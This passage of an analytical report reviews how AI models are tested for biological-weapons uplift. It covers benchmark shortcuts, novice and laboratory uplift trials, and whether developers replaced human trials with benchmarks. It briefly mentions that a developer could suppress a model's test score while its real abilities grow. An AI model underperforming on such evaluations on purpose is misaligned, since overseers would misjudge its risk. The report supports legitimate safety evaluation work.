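O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and used the other 868 as a stricter test. Their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% on the full set but 43.2% on the stricter one, so its lead over guessing shrank from 28 points to 18. Part of that drop was to be expected, because models find the removed questions easy. A model trained on heavily filtered text scored 34.7% on the stricter set, more than eight points below the unfiltered model. This gap is evidence that WMDP does measure knowledge, though less cleanly than its raw scores suggest. When the team had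 the models judge each answer separately, without comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

These shortcuts complicate research on unlearning, which aims to lower a model's score to 25%. Two of the methods Wang and colleagues compared left a model at 36% and 41% on WMDP's biology questions. The longest-option rule scores higher than both, so these methods may have removed more knowledge than the scores indicate. Because of the shortcuts, a high WMDP score in a risk report is less alarming and a low one is slightly more reassuring. VCT's select-all format prevents at least the longest-option rule from working.

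A low score on a test of what a model remembers is also weak rule-out evidence because the model may do better when it can search the literature. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Models that had never learned the material did well once they could read it. The team pointed out, though, that a person with the same search tool could find the paper too, which limits how much the model adds.

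### Novices with models and models alone

Benchmarks normally test a model by itself, but in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave benchmark tasks to people. The tasks came from eight sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench, several of SecureBio's newer tests and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, attempted the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

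Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making them 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.05. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. This is still a much clearer effect than RAND or OpenAI found with 2023 models.

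The table compares novices who had models with other groups on seven of the tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | Novices without models 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without models 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best model alone 49.2% |
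| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 77.8% | Novices without models 16.7% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices without models 58.2% |

On most tests, the best model working alone did better than novices who had models to help them, and on the molecular biology test it scored nearly twice as high. A developer that published only the model's score would have overstated what these people could do with it. Most of the novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them. But a novice who checks an expert-level answer can easily reject a correct one, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

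Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. The result supports this only weakly, because some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online and the team stopped collecting data on it early.

Long-Form Virology is the only set on which models did not help. Everyone working on it received the key scientific paper at the start, so the models may have helped on the other sets mainly by finding and explaining information. That would fit the results O'Brien and colleagues got with abstracts. The team also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this the least reliable of the eight comparisons.

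The finding that novices outscored experts on three of four tests also needs some discounting. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. Some novices had experience testing or prompting language models, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence of what a benchmark score means, because it measures success by the benchmark itself. It shows that a novice can obtain many of a model's answers, but it cannot show that those answers would help anyone in a laboratory. Seven of the 19 authors worked at SecureBio, which had built at least five of the eight sets.

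### Ten people at Los Alamos

A small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory judged participants by a physical result instead of an answer key. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five employees ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five others only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

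Three of the five people with the model completed the work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four. After second attempts, four people with the model and three without it had completed the work. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the intended protein in samples from only three people with the model and two without it.

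Even these counts are not a clean comparison, because specialists helped participants who got stuck. The team was mainly trying out the method and wanted everyone to get as far as possible. It concluded that the task had been too easy. If most people succeed with only the internet, even a very good model can't raise the success rate much.

The team's observations were more informative than its measurements. In early practice runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its replies were so long that people lost time reading them. A question set would reward a correct but exhaustive answer, even though it may hinder a beginner working at a bench.

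### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025 was about fifteen times as large. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They had chosen the models for their scores on VCT and two parts of LAB-Bench, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. The trial was therefore close to a direct check on whether high scores on those tests mean a model can help a novice.

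Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols or technical instruction. They worked alone on five tasks. The first was a warm-up that tested whether they could measure out small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

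Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

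| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

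Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks but assumes the effects are related, so the plentiful cell culture results help inform the estimates for tasks that few people finished. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

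The best guess is therefore that models give a modest benefit. The same estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32 times the rate without models, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets more people past an early step will usually be ahead at the later ones too. Still, it suggests that models helped beginners get started, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

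The trial could easily have missed an important effect because so few people completed the core tasks. It was unlikely to detect a doubling of the odds of success and had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the main result alone does not rule out a doubling. The combined estimate makes it unlikely that the success rate on a typical task increased by more than 2.6 times, but it depends on an analysis the team had not planned.

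Even with this uncertainty, the contrast with the written tests is large. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using much the same generation of models had multiplied their accuracy by about three and a half. The Active Site participants also had access throughout to o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on VCT.

These results can all be true because they measure different things. A VCT score compares a model with experts, while the trial compared beginners who had models with beginners who had search engines, textbooks and videos. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that outscores virologists adds little if a beginner can learn the same technique by watching someone do it.

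The form of the questions also matters, because VCT describes each problem in an expert's technical language, while a beginner has to describe it without that vocabulary. According to Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with them would not obviously have helped. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

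The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or join the separate tasks into a single project. But they worked alone for four hours a day, could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person with more time, or with software designed to guide laboratory work, might get more from the same models. Nobody yet knows which set of differences matters more.

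### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome.

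| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they expected beginners to do well with or without AI. Judging by the median forecasts, they expected models to raise the completion rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. There were only 17 virologists, so this pattern could be due to chance.

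The forecasters had greatly overestimated how much the models would help, but the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

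They would also have reacted to a positive result. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did, they put the probability of an outbreak at 0.7%. These are opinions about a rare event, so they cannot validate the trial as a measure of risk, but they do indicate that people who assess the risk would treat a trial as evidence in either direction. Another high score on a test that models have already mastered could hardly change their estimates.

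### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some readers took the Active Site result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text cannot convey. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, presents evidence for the second view. The researchers used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find where they had failed at the DNA task.

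Before doing any assembly, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied set and pick a method for joining them. This is desk work that a model can in principle get entirely right. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Counting these people as correct made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, so Rodriguez and colleagues recounted by what each person used in their last attempt.

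| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 31 made a choice that could not have worked, and 17 made a workable choice but still failed. Among the 29 who reached the hands-on step with a workable choice, 41% succeeded. On the original count, this success rate would have been 21%.

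Wrong advice therefore seems to explain a good part of the poor result on this task. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, had also reported that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026).

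If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make a workable choice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the group without them. But people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways, so Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%. If, with better advice, the 31 who chose wrongly had succeeded half as often as the others, the total would be about 18, or 24%.

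The effect on the main outcome would have been smaller. Completing all three core tasks also required producing a virus, which only about 14 of the 77 people with models managed. Perfect advice on DNA could have raised the number who completed all three from four to 14 at most, unless the time saved had helped them with the other tasks. Fourteen people would be 18% of the group, below the 27% the median forecaster expected.

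It is also unclear how much the two groups differed in their errors, because the counts in the table cover only people with models. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, and people who relied on the internet may have made similar mistakes afterwards. If so, the models did not make anyone worse off than a search engine would have, but they gave no advantage at a step where a better model could have.

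The single-task results fit this account better than they fit a simple barrier of tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Models seemed to help most with cell culture and helped least with assembling DNA, which includes a puzzle that can be solved on a computer. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice failed.

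Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. This inference is reasonable for the DNA choices, because the correct answer is known and anyone with the materials list can check a model's advice against it. It is less secure as a prediction about people, because a beginner still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. Testing newer models for the errors that mattered in 2025 will also not reveal any new errors they introduce.

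SecureBio supplies benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If beginners failed because of errors that a computer-based test could have caught, such tests are more relevant to real risk than the trial suggested. RAND has less at stake, and its 2024 study had found no benefit from AI. The counts are based on notebooks that another team could recode. They also reflect poorly on SecureBio's best-known product, because models that beat most virologists on VCT could not reliably guide people through a desk exercise. The evidence that models gave bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that better models would produce more successful beginners.

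### Calibrating cheap tests on trials

People who run trials and people who build benchmarks have proposed similar ways to combine the two. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

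Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a model is more helpful than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The proposal also assumes that the risk in the months between trials is tolerable. If trials took as long to publish as Active Site's did, each trial's results would come out after the next trial had begun.

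He thinks a trial could understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well and outside developers may later build tools that make it more helpful. He calls trials perhaps "first among equals" and wants policymakers to consider the other evidence too.

SecureBio has a more specific idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. The AI counterpart would be a cheap test whose results track how much a model helps people.

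To find a benchmark that predicts uplift, researchers would start with the conversations recorded during a trial. Suppose one model led participants into a common mistake and another helped them avoid it. Researchers would write a benchmark task about that mistake and check whether the gap between the two models' scores matches the gap in how much they helped participants. If it does, developers could run the benchmark on each new model before release and estimate that model's uplift without recruiting anyone. SecureBio thinks a few well-designed trials could support a much larger programme of cheap testing.

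The Los Alamos team, which has no benchmark business to promote, recommends almost the same plan. One or more large trials would establish where and how models help, and researchers would then turn those moments into simulated tasks with text, images and sound. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is an early step toward this, because it identifies a decision that many participants got wrong and that a program could present to any model.

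Benchmark scores are still far from a working correlate of uplift. Active Site's trial gives only one result for all its models together, so it cannot show how uplift changes as scores rise. Even two trials might not be enough. Suppose that a benchmark score rises from 45% to 60% between two generations of models, and that two trials, each with 77 people using one of the generations, find completion rates of 5% and 15%. Each extra point on the benchmark would then appear to add about 0.7 percentage points to the completion rate. But sampling error alone would leave a 95% range from almost zero to about 1.3 points, too wide for a developer to predict much about the next model.

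Studying individual steps would help, because each participant supplies several observations and more people succeed at the early steps than at the whole sequence. Researchers could test whether a model's accuracy on a given decision predicts how many of its users get past that point. Each model would need its own group of participants, or at least records showing which model's advice each person followed.

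Even a benchmark score that correlated with real-world help would need regular checking. People are becoming more familiar with AI models, so the same score may correspond to more help in 2027 than in 2025. Once a score affects whether a company can release a model, the company also has a reason to keep the score low. SecureBio acknowledges that a developer could suppress a model's performance on the test while its real abilities kept growing. It says the link between benchmark scores and potential harm is currently "poorly understood".

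## Whether costlier testing was displaced

Weak benchmarks matter less if developers also test their models with people. The concern is that benchmark scores gave developers a reason to stop this testing or never start it.

### What Epoch AI counted

The best-known figures on the mix of tests come from a June 2025 survey by Ho and Berg, who put benchmarks at about 40% of the tests for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind. Each percentage describes the tests in a single report, which covered Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg sorted the tests by format and by whether a program or a person graded them, and counted the four parts of LAB-Bench as one test. That left ten tests for Anthropic, four for OpenAI and five for Google DeepMind.

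With so few tests, the percentages depend heavily on the counting rules. OpenAI's share is 50%, but it would be 75% if Ho and Berg had included an open-ended test that a program graded. If each part of LAB-Bench counted separately, Anthropic's share would rise from 40% (4 of 10) to 54% (7 of 13). One more expert exercise at Google DeepMind would have lowered its share from 80% to 67%.

The table regroups their counts by who did the work and adds three reports from 2026, counted the same way. The Beam row covers biology only.

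| Model | Automated tests | Graded by hand | Red-teaming or trials | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Code World Model (May 2026) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam (November 2026) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The survey covered five other developers. Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks, partly by red-teaming, but gave no details. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing at xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI wrote in a draft of its safety policy that it had "examined utilizing" four tests, but did not indicate that it had run them.

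Ho and Berg counted a release as tested only if the developer published at least a line or two about its methods and results, so their survey records what companies published. A developer that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing about it would look the same as one that did no testing.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough to follow its testing from model to model. Its report on Claude 3 described two or three biological tests in several paragraphs. About fifteen months later, the report on Claude Opus 4 described ten tests over more than ten pages, and three of them were red-teaming exercises or uplift trials. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes three such exercises or trials. Anthropic's published testing involving people therefore grew while question sets were becoming common, and then held steady.

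Anthropic's use of question sets shrank over the last of those years. For Mythos Preview, it left out every chemical and biological test that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated, and VCT is the only one of the three published sets still on its list. It also dropped SecureBio's automated questions on creative biology because expert red-teaming had superseded them, which is the reverse of the displacement that critics of benchmarks fear. Yet the automated share of Anthropic's tests rose from 40% to 57%, because it had also dropped the tests graded by hand. Crowding out would raise that share too, but the number of exercises with people had not fallen.

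The exercises were demanding. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, and five attempts by the model alone averaged 4.0. The best protocol contained two errors.

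In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model. Their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, with two biologists giving it a 3 and nobody giving it a 4. Anthropic would have needed a 4 from at least a third of the panel to suspect that the model could help create novel weapons.

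Each of these exercises counts as one test in the table, as does a benchmark run, so a count of tests doesn't show how much more work the exercises took. The 28 people in the protocol trial had up to 448 hours in total, not counting the time spent grading their protocols. Running VCT on the same model required no participants.

Automated tests also made it easier to fit in testing with people before release. Trials and red-teaming take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, chosen partly on its automated scores. It then compared that version's scores with the released version's, and took their similarity as evidence that the experts' findings still applied. This is a sensible use of a benchmark if the two versions don't differ in ways the automated tests miss. But the experts mainly criticised overconfidence and poor strategic judgement, which a question set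 would probably not detect.

The evidence from Anthropic's later models is less clear. Cheap tests replaced expensive ones for Claude Opus 5, but only because Anthropic already had Claude Mythos 5, which it expected to be at least as capable.

The expert panel for Claude Mythos 5.1 may have been smaller than the one in April. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, three of them on chemical weapons. If the panel did shrink, new benchmarks were probably not the cause, because the reviewers knew of no new automated test for novel weapons at Anthropic after May 2026. They objected that Anthropic's conclusion depended too much on the subjective judgement of a few people. They asked for more experts, and also for more automated tests because they expect slow expert exercises to become impractical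 as models improve.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

The evidence for displacement is stronger at OpenAI. Its 2024 trial with GPT-4 had 100 participants, but by June 2025 Ho and Berg found that only Anthropic explicitly claimed to have run uplift trials in biology with its current leading models. None of the four tests in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini report compared people with and without a model, and the report's biological section was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. The costly method came first and disappeared from the published record after question sets had spread, as would be expected if they had crowded it out.

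The same sequence has other explanations. In 2024 OpenAI objected that trials were expensive and could spread dangerous information, and both objections would hold even if benchmarks did not exist. OpenAI had also just paid for a trial that found no statistically significant effect, so its managers may have seen little reason to pay for another.

Published sets did not fill the gap alone. OpenAI's o3 report included an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting and a private set of long-form questions. If anything displaced the trial, it was cheaper testing in general, much of it unpublished. OpenAI has also used specialists since then, for example when SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5.

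Meta's published work with people also declined. Ho and Berg mention a text-based uplift trial for Llama 3, and Meta reported at least some red-teaming for Llama 4. For its Code World Model (CWM), Meta assessed chemical and biological risk with automated tests alone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* divides them into public and private ones:

- **Public:** WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and BioLP-Bench, which plants errors in laboratory protocols.
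- **Private:** VCT, SecureBio's tests on molecular biology and human pathogens, and two sets that Meta calls its BioKnowledge Proxy and BioProtocol Proxy.

Meta therefore did more than use freely available benchmarks. Its private tests target capabilities more directly related to the danger, and outsiders cannot easily train a model on their questions. But they are still benchmarks, and none of them measures what a person could do with the model's answers.

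CWM is a poor test of whether Meta gave up trials, because it is a fairly small model built for programming. Meta wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the risk from open models already available, and could answer that with little effort by comparing scores. The lack of a trial for Meta's most capable model would be stronger evidence that Meta gave up trials.

Google DeepMind's apparent lack of a trial is harder to excuse on grounds of cost or relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model, and a company of Google's size could afford a text-based trial, yet the Future of Life Institute's 2025 list includes none from Google DeepMind. There is no sign that the company dropped an earlier trial, so question sets crowded one out only if the company would have started a trial without them. The company's own report may also understate the trials it supports, because developers' system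 cards need not mention trials they help to fund through the Frontier Model Forum, such as Active Site's.

### New trials at Amazon and Reflection

Two developers outside Ho and Berg's survey published trials in 2026. Amazon's was by far the larger, with 527 participants across four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues had 67 specialists grade the plans, and each plan received four to six ratings.

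The study by Gupta and colleagues could detect whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch or improve one they had already written. For writing from scratch, the biology part of the study compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who had only public tools. For improving a plan, it compared the first and revised versions from 45 of those 90.

The study used a strict definition of material uplift. On at least one measure of a plan's quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this definition. The biology plans did not, although specialists rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted ones as equivalent to an expert's.

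The definition requires both kinds of help, so it guards well against false alarms but could miss a model that helps only with revision. In chemistry, for instance, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. The trial still produced findings that a single benchmark score could not. Gupta and colleagues argue that general benchmarks cannot predict how a model's effect will differ between domains.

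They also say that the cost of expert grading is a serious limit on repeating such work, and suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check. If that proved reliable, it would reduce one of the largest costs of a text-based trial.

Reflection, a new developer of open models, ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model already available. A specialist graded their plans on 14 points, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence.

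The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a mean score of 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group. These means are weak evidence about the two models because nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The other nine people in the Kimi group averaged about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial could not measure uplift, because no participants worked with the internet alone. But the 17 zeros suggest that most novices using either model remained far from a workable plan, at least within five hours.

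The same report describes six automated biology benchmarks, all from SecureBio. On the text-only part of a revised VCT, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, compared with 21.1% for experts. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%. These results are far more precise than the trial's, and they let Reflection compare Beam with twelve other open models. They would have been enough if Reflection had only wanted that comparison, but it also paid for a trial and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

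Both trials relied on the consultancy Nemesys Insights, which helped run Amazon's study and wrote the grading scheme for Reflection's. A supplier that works for several developers could make trials cheaper and more comparable, much as SecureBio has done for benchmarks. These two studies are not comparable, though, because they used different tasks, participants and scales.

### Developers with little beyond benchmark scores

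Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses 18 models from seven developers, describes human studies as the most direct way to measure the risk. It uses automated benchmarks because the lab lacked such studies and private data. It presents the scores as a preliminary check that can show when a fuller evaluation is needed.

The scores on WMDP's biology questions were of little use even as a preliminary check on which models to examine more closely, because all 18 models beat the expert baseline of 60.5%. Scores ranged from 71.6%, for a Llama model with only eight billion parameters, to 87.7%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Shanghai AI Lab concluded only that it could not rule out a need for stronger safeguards on most of the models.

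Available benchmarks also determined what the assessment covered. Shanghai AI Lab considered autonomous biological research by AI, and the use of language models with specialised biological tools, to be potentially significant, but left both out because no standardised benchmarks existed for them. This is the clearest documented case of benchmarks narrowing a risk assessment. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks displaced costlier testing, because the laboratory had no human studies for them to replace.

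The assessment's 18 models included some from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, three of the four developers for which Ho and Berg had found no information on biological testing. Because WMDP and LAB-Bench were public, outsiders could measure these models without the developers' cooperation, which would have been difficult in a trial. In 2026, Reflection used SecureBio's private tests to do the same for models including several from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba.

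### Substitute, complement or minimum

Benchmarks may have replaced costlier tests, prompted them, or led developers to publish at least some results where they would otherwise have published none. Some evidence supports each possibility.

The case that question sets replaced costlier trials rests mainly on OpenAI and Meta, which published trials before question sets became widespread and did not continue them in later reports. Claude Opus 5 is another example, where the only tests were automated. Substitution was easiest while models still scored below experts, because a low score could seem reassuring.

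But the idea that benchmarks displaced costlier trials fits the later record poorly. Anthropic kept running trials while it dropped benchmarks, and Amazon and Reflection began publishing trials when more biology benchmarks were available than ever. If cheap benchmark scores had satisfied everyone who wanted evidence, these companies would have had little reason to pay for trials.

Two examples fit the second possibility, that high benchmark scores give a reason to do more expensive testing. In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline on VCT to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic then asks whether such knowledge is useful in practice, which a higher score on the same test cannot show. Active Site likewise chose the models for its laboratory trial by their benchmark scores.

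The order of events does not prove that the scores caused the later work. Anthropic was already paying experts to question its models in 2023, two years before VCT, and its safety policy would have required some assessment of weapons risk anyway. VCT probably had more effect on what Anthropic tested, and how urgently, than on whether it tested with people at all.

The need for experts has also grown for a reason unrelated to any one benchmark. Anthropic now treats its most capable models as able to help with known weapons, so the remaining question is whether they could help create new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Experts can at least assess whether a model's ideas are new and workable, which troubleshooting questions with known answers do little to test.

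Benchmarks have been most useful as a minimum level of testing for open models and smaller developers. A company can run them with few staff, and outsiders can run them if the company does not. Without benchmarks, there would probably be no published evidence on many of the models that Shanghai AI Lab tested. Ho and Berg suggest that developers still use saturated tests for a similar reason, because running an existing evaluation is easier than inventing one and allows comparisons.

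A minimum can still discourage further testing if readers accept it as sufficient. A developer that publishes a WMDP score looks more responsible than one that publishes nothing, even if every current model gets a similar score. It is unknown whether this has stopped any developer from running a trial, because developers have no incentive to announce that they cancelled a study once critics were satisfied with a score.

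The published evidence suggests that benchmarks mostly accompanied costlier testing at the developers that do the most of it, and were a minimum at other developers. Benchmarks plausibly replaced costlier testing at OpenAI and Meta between 2024 and 2025, and for routine releases such as Opus 5. But the evidence does not show that benchmarks displaced trials with human participants across the industry. There are more published trials from 2026 than from early 2024, and one of the 2026 trials is far larger than the earlier ones.

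### What spending and staffing records would show

Records of specialists' time would be the most useful evidence, because benchmarks and trials are most likely to compete for that time. Suppose a developer used 600 specialist hours on a trial and 100 on question sets for one model. If the figures for the next model were 200 and 500, with the same total, they would suggest that the developer had moved time from the trial to the question sets. If they were 600 and 500, the developer would have added benchmarks without taking time from the trial. The developer could publish one trial and two question sets in all these cases, so a count of published tests might not show the difference.

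When developers spend money on trials is as informative as how much they spend. If high scores prompt trials, spending on trials should rise in the months after a model passes an expert baseline. If benchmarks replace trials, spending should fall after a developer gets access to a new question set. Developers obtained VCT at different times, so a researcher could compare each developer's spending before and after it got the test, although with so few companies, one company's unusual budget could determine the result.

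Even complete accounts would not reveal a trial that nobody proposed because a score already seemed sufficient. Researchers would need internal planning documents or interviews with the people who decided what to test. The best evidence would be a proposal for a trial that managers rejected, with their reasons. If they rejected it because the model had done acceptably on VCT, that would suggest the benchmark displaced the trial, whereas objections to the price or the effect on the release date would suggest budget or time constraints.

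Secrecy makes published reports a biased sample of all testing. Developers can report a VCT score without revealing anything dangerous, but a plan written by a trial participant may be too hazardous to publish. Amazon does not name the model in its study. Ho and Berg note that the British government's AI safety institute assessed five models in May 2024 without naming them, and that RAND had studied more than 30 models across several analyses. Anthropic says it supports longer-term studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills, but gives no budget or sample size for them in the Mythos Preview card. Published reports therefore probably overstate the share of testing that consists of benchmarks, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

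Developers could publish hours, budgets and participant numbers without helping an attacker. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want Anthropic to let an outside assessor see all the non-public data behind its decision and publish conclusions about the risk. The same assessor could report how much specialist time went into each kind of test.

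## Whether AI policy adopted a question-answering picture of the risk

A question set represents the danger as a non-expert asking a model for knowledge they lack. Policymakers who assumed this was the whole risk would focus on the information chatbots can provide, and neglect defenses that do not depend on the model and other ways AI could help an attacker.

### What question sets leave out

Written questions cover the part of weapons development that can be done on paper. Virology experts quoted by Ho and Berg say that making synthetic viruses requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. No question set measures whether a model could help someone get access to such a laboratory. This omission matters less when assessing the risk from the many people who already work in one.

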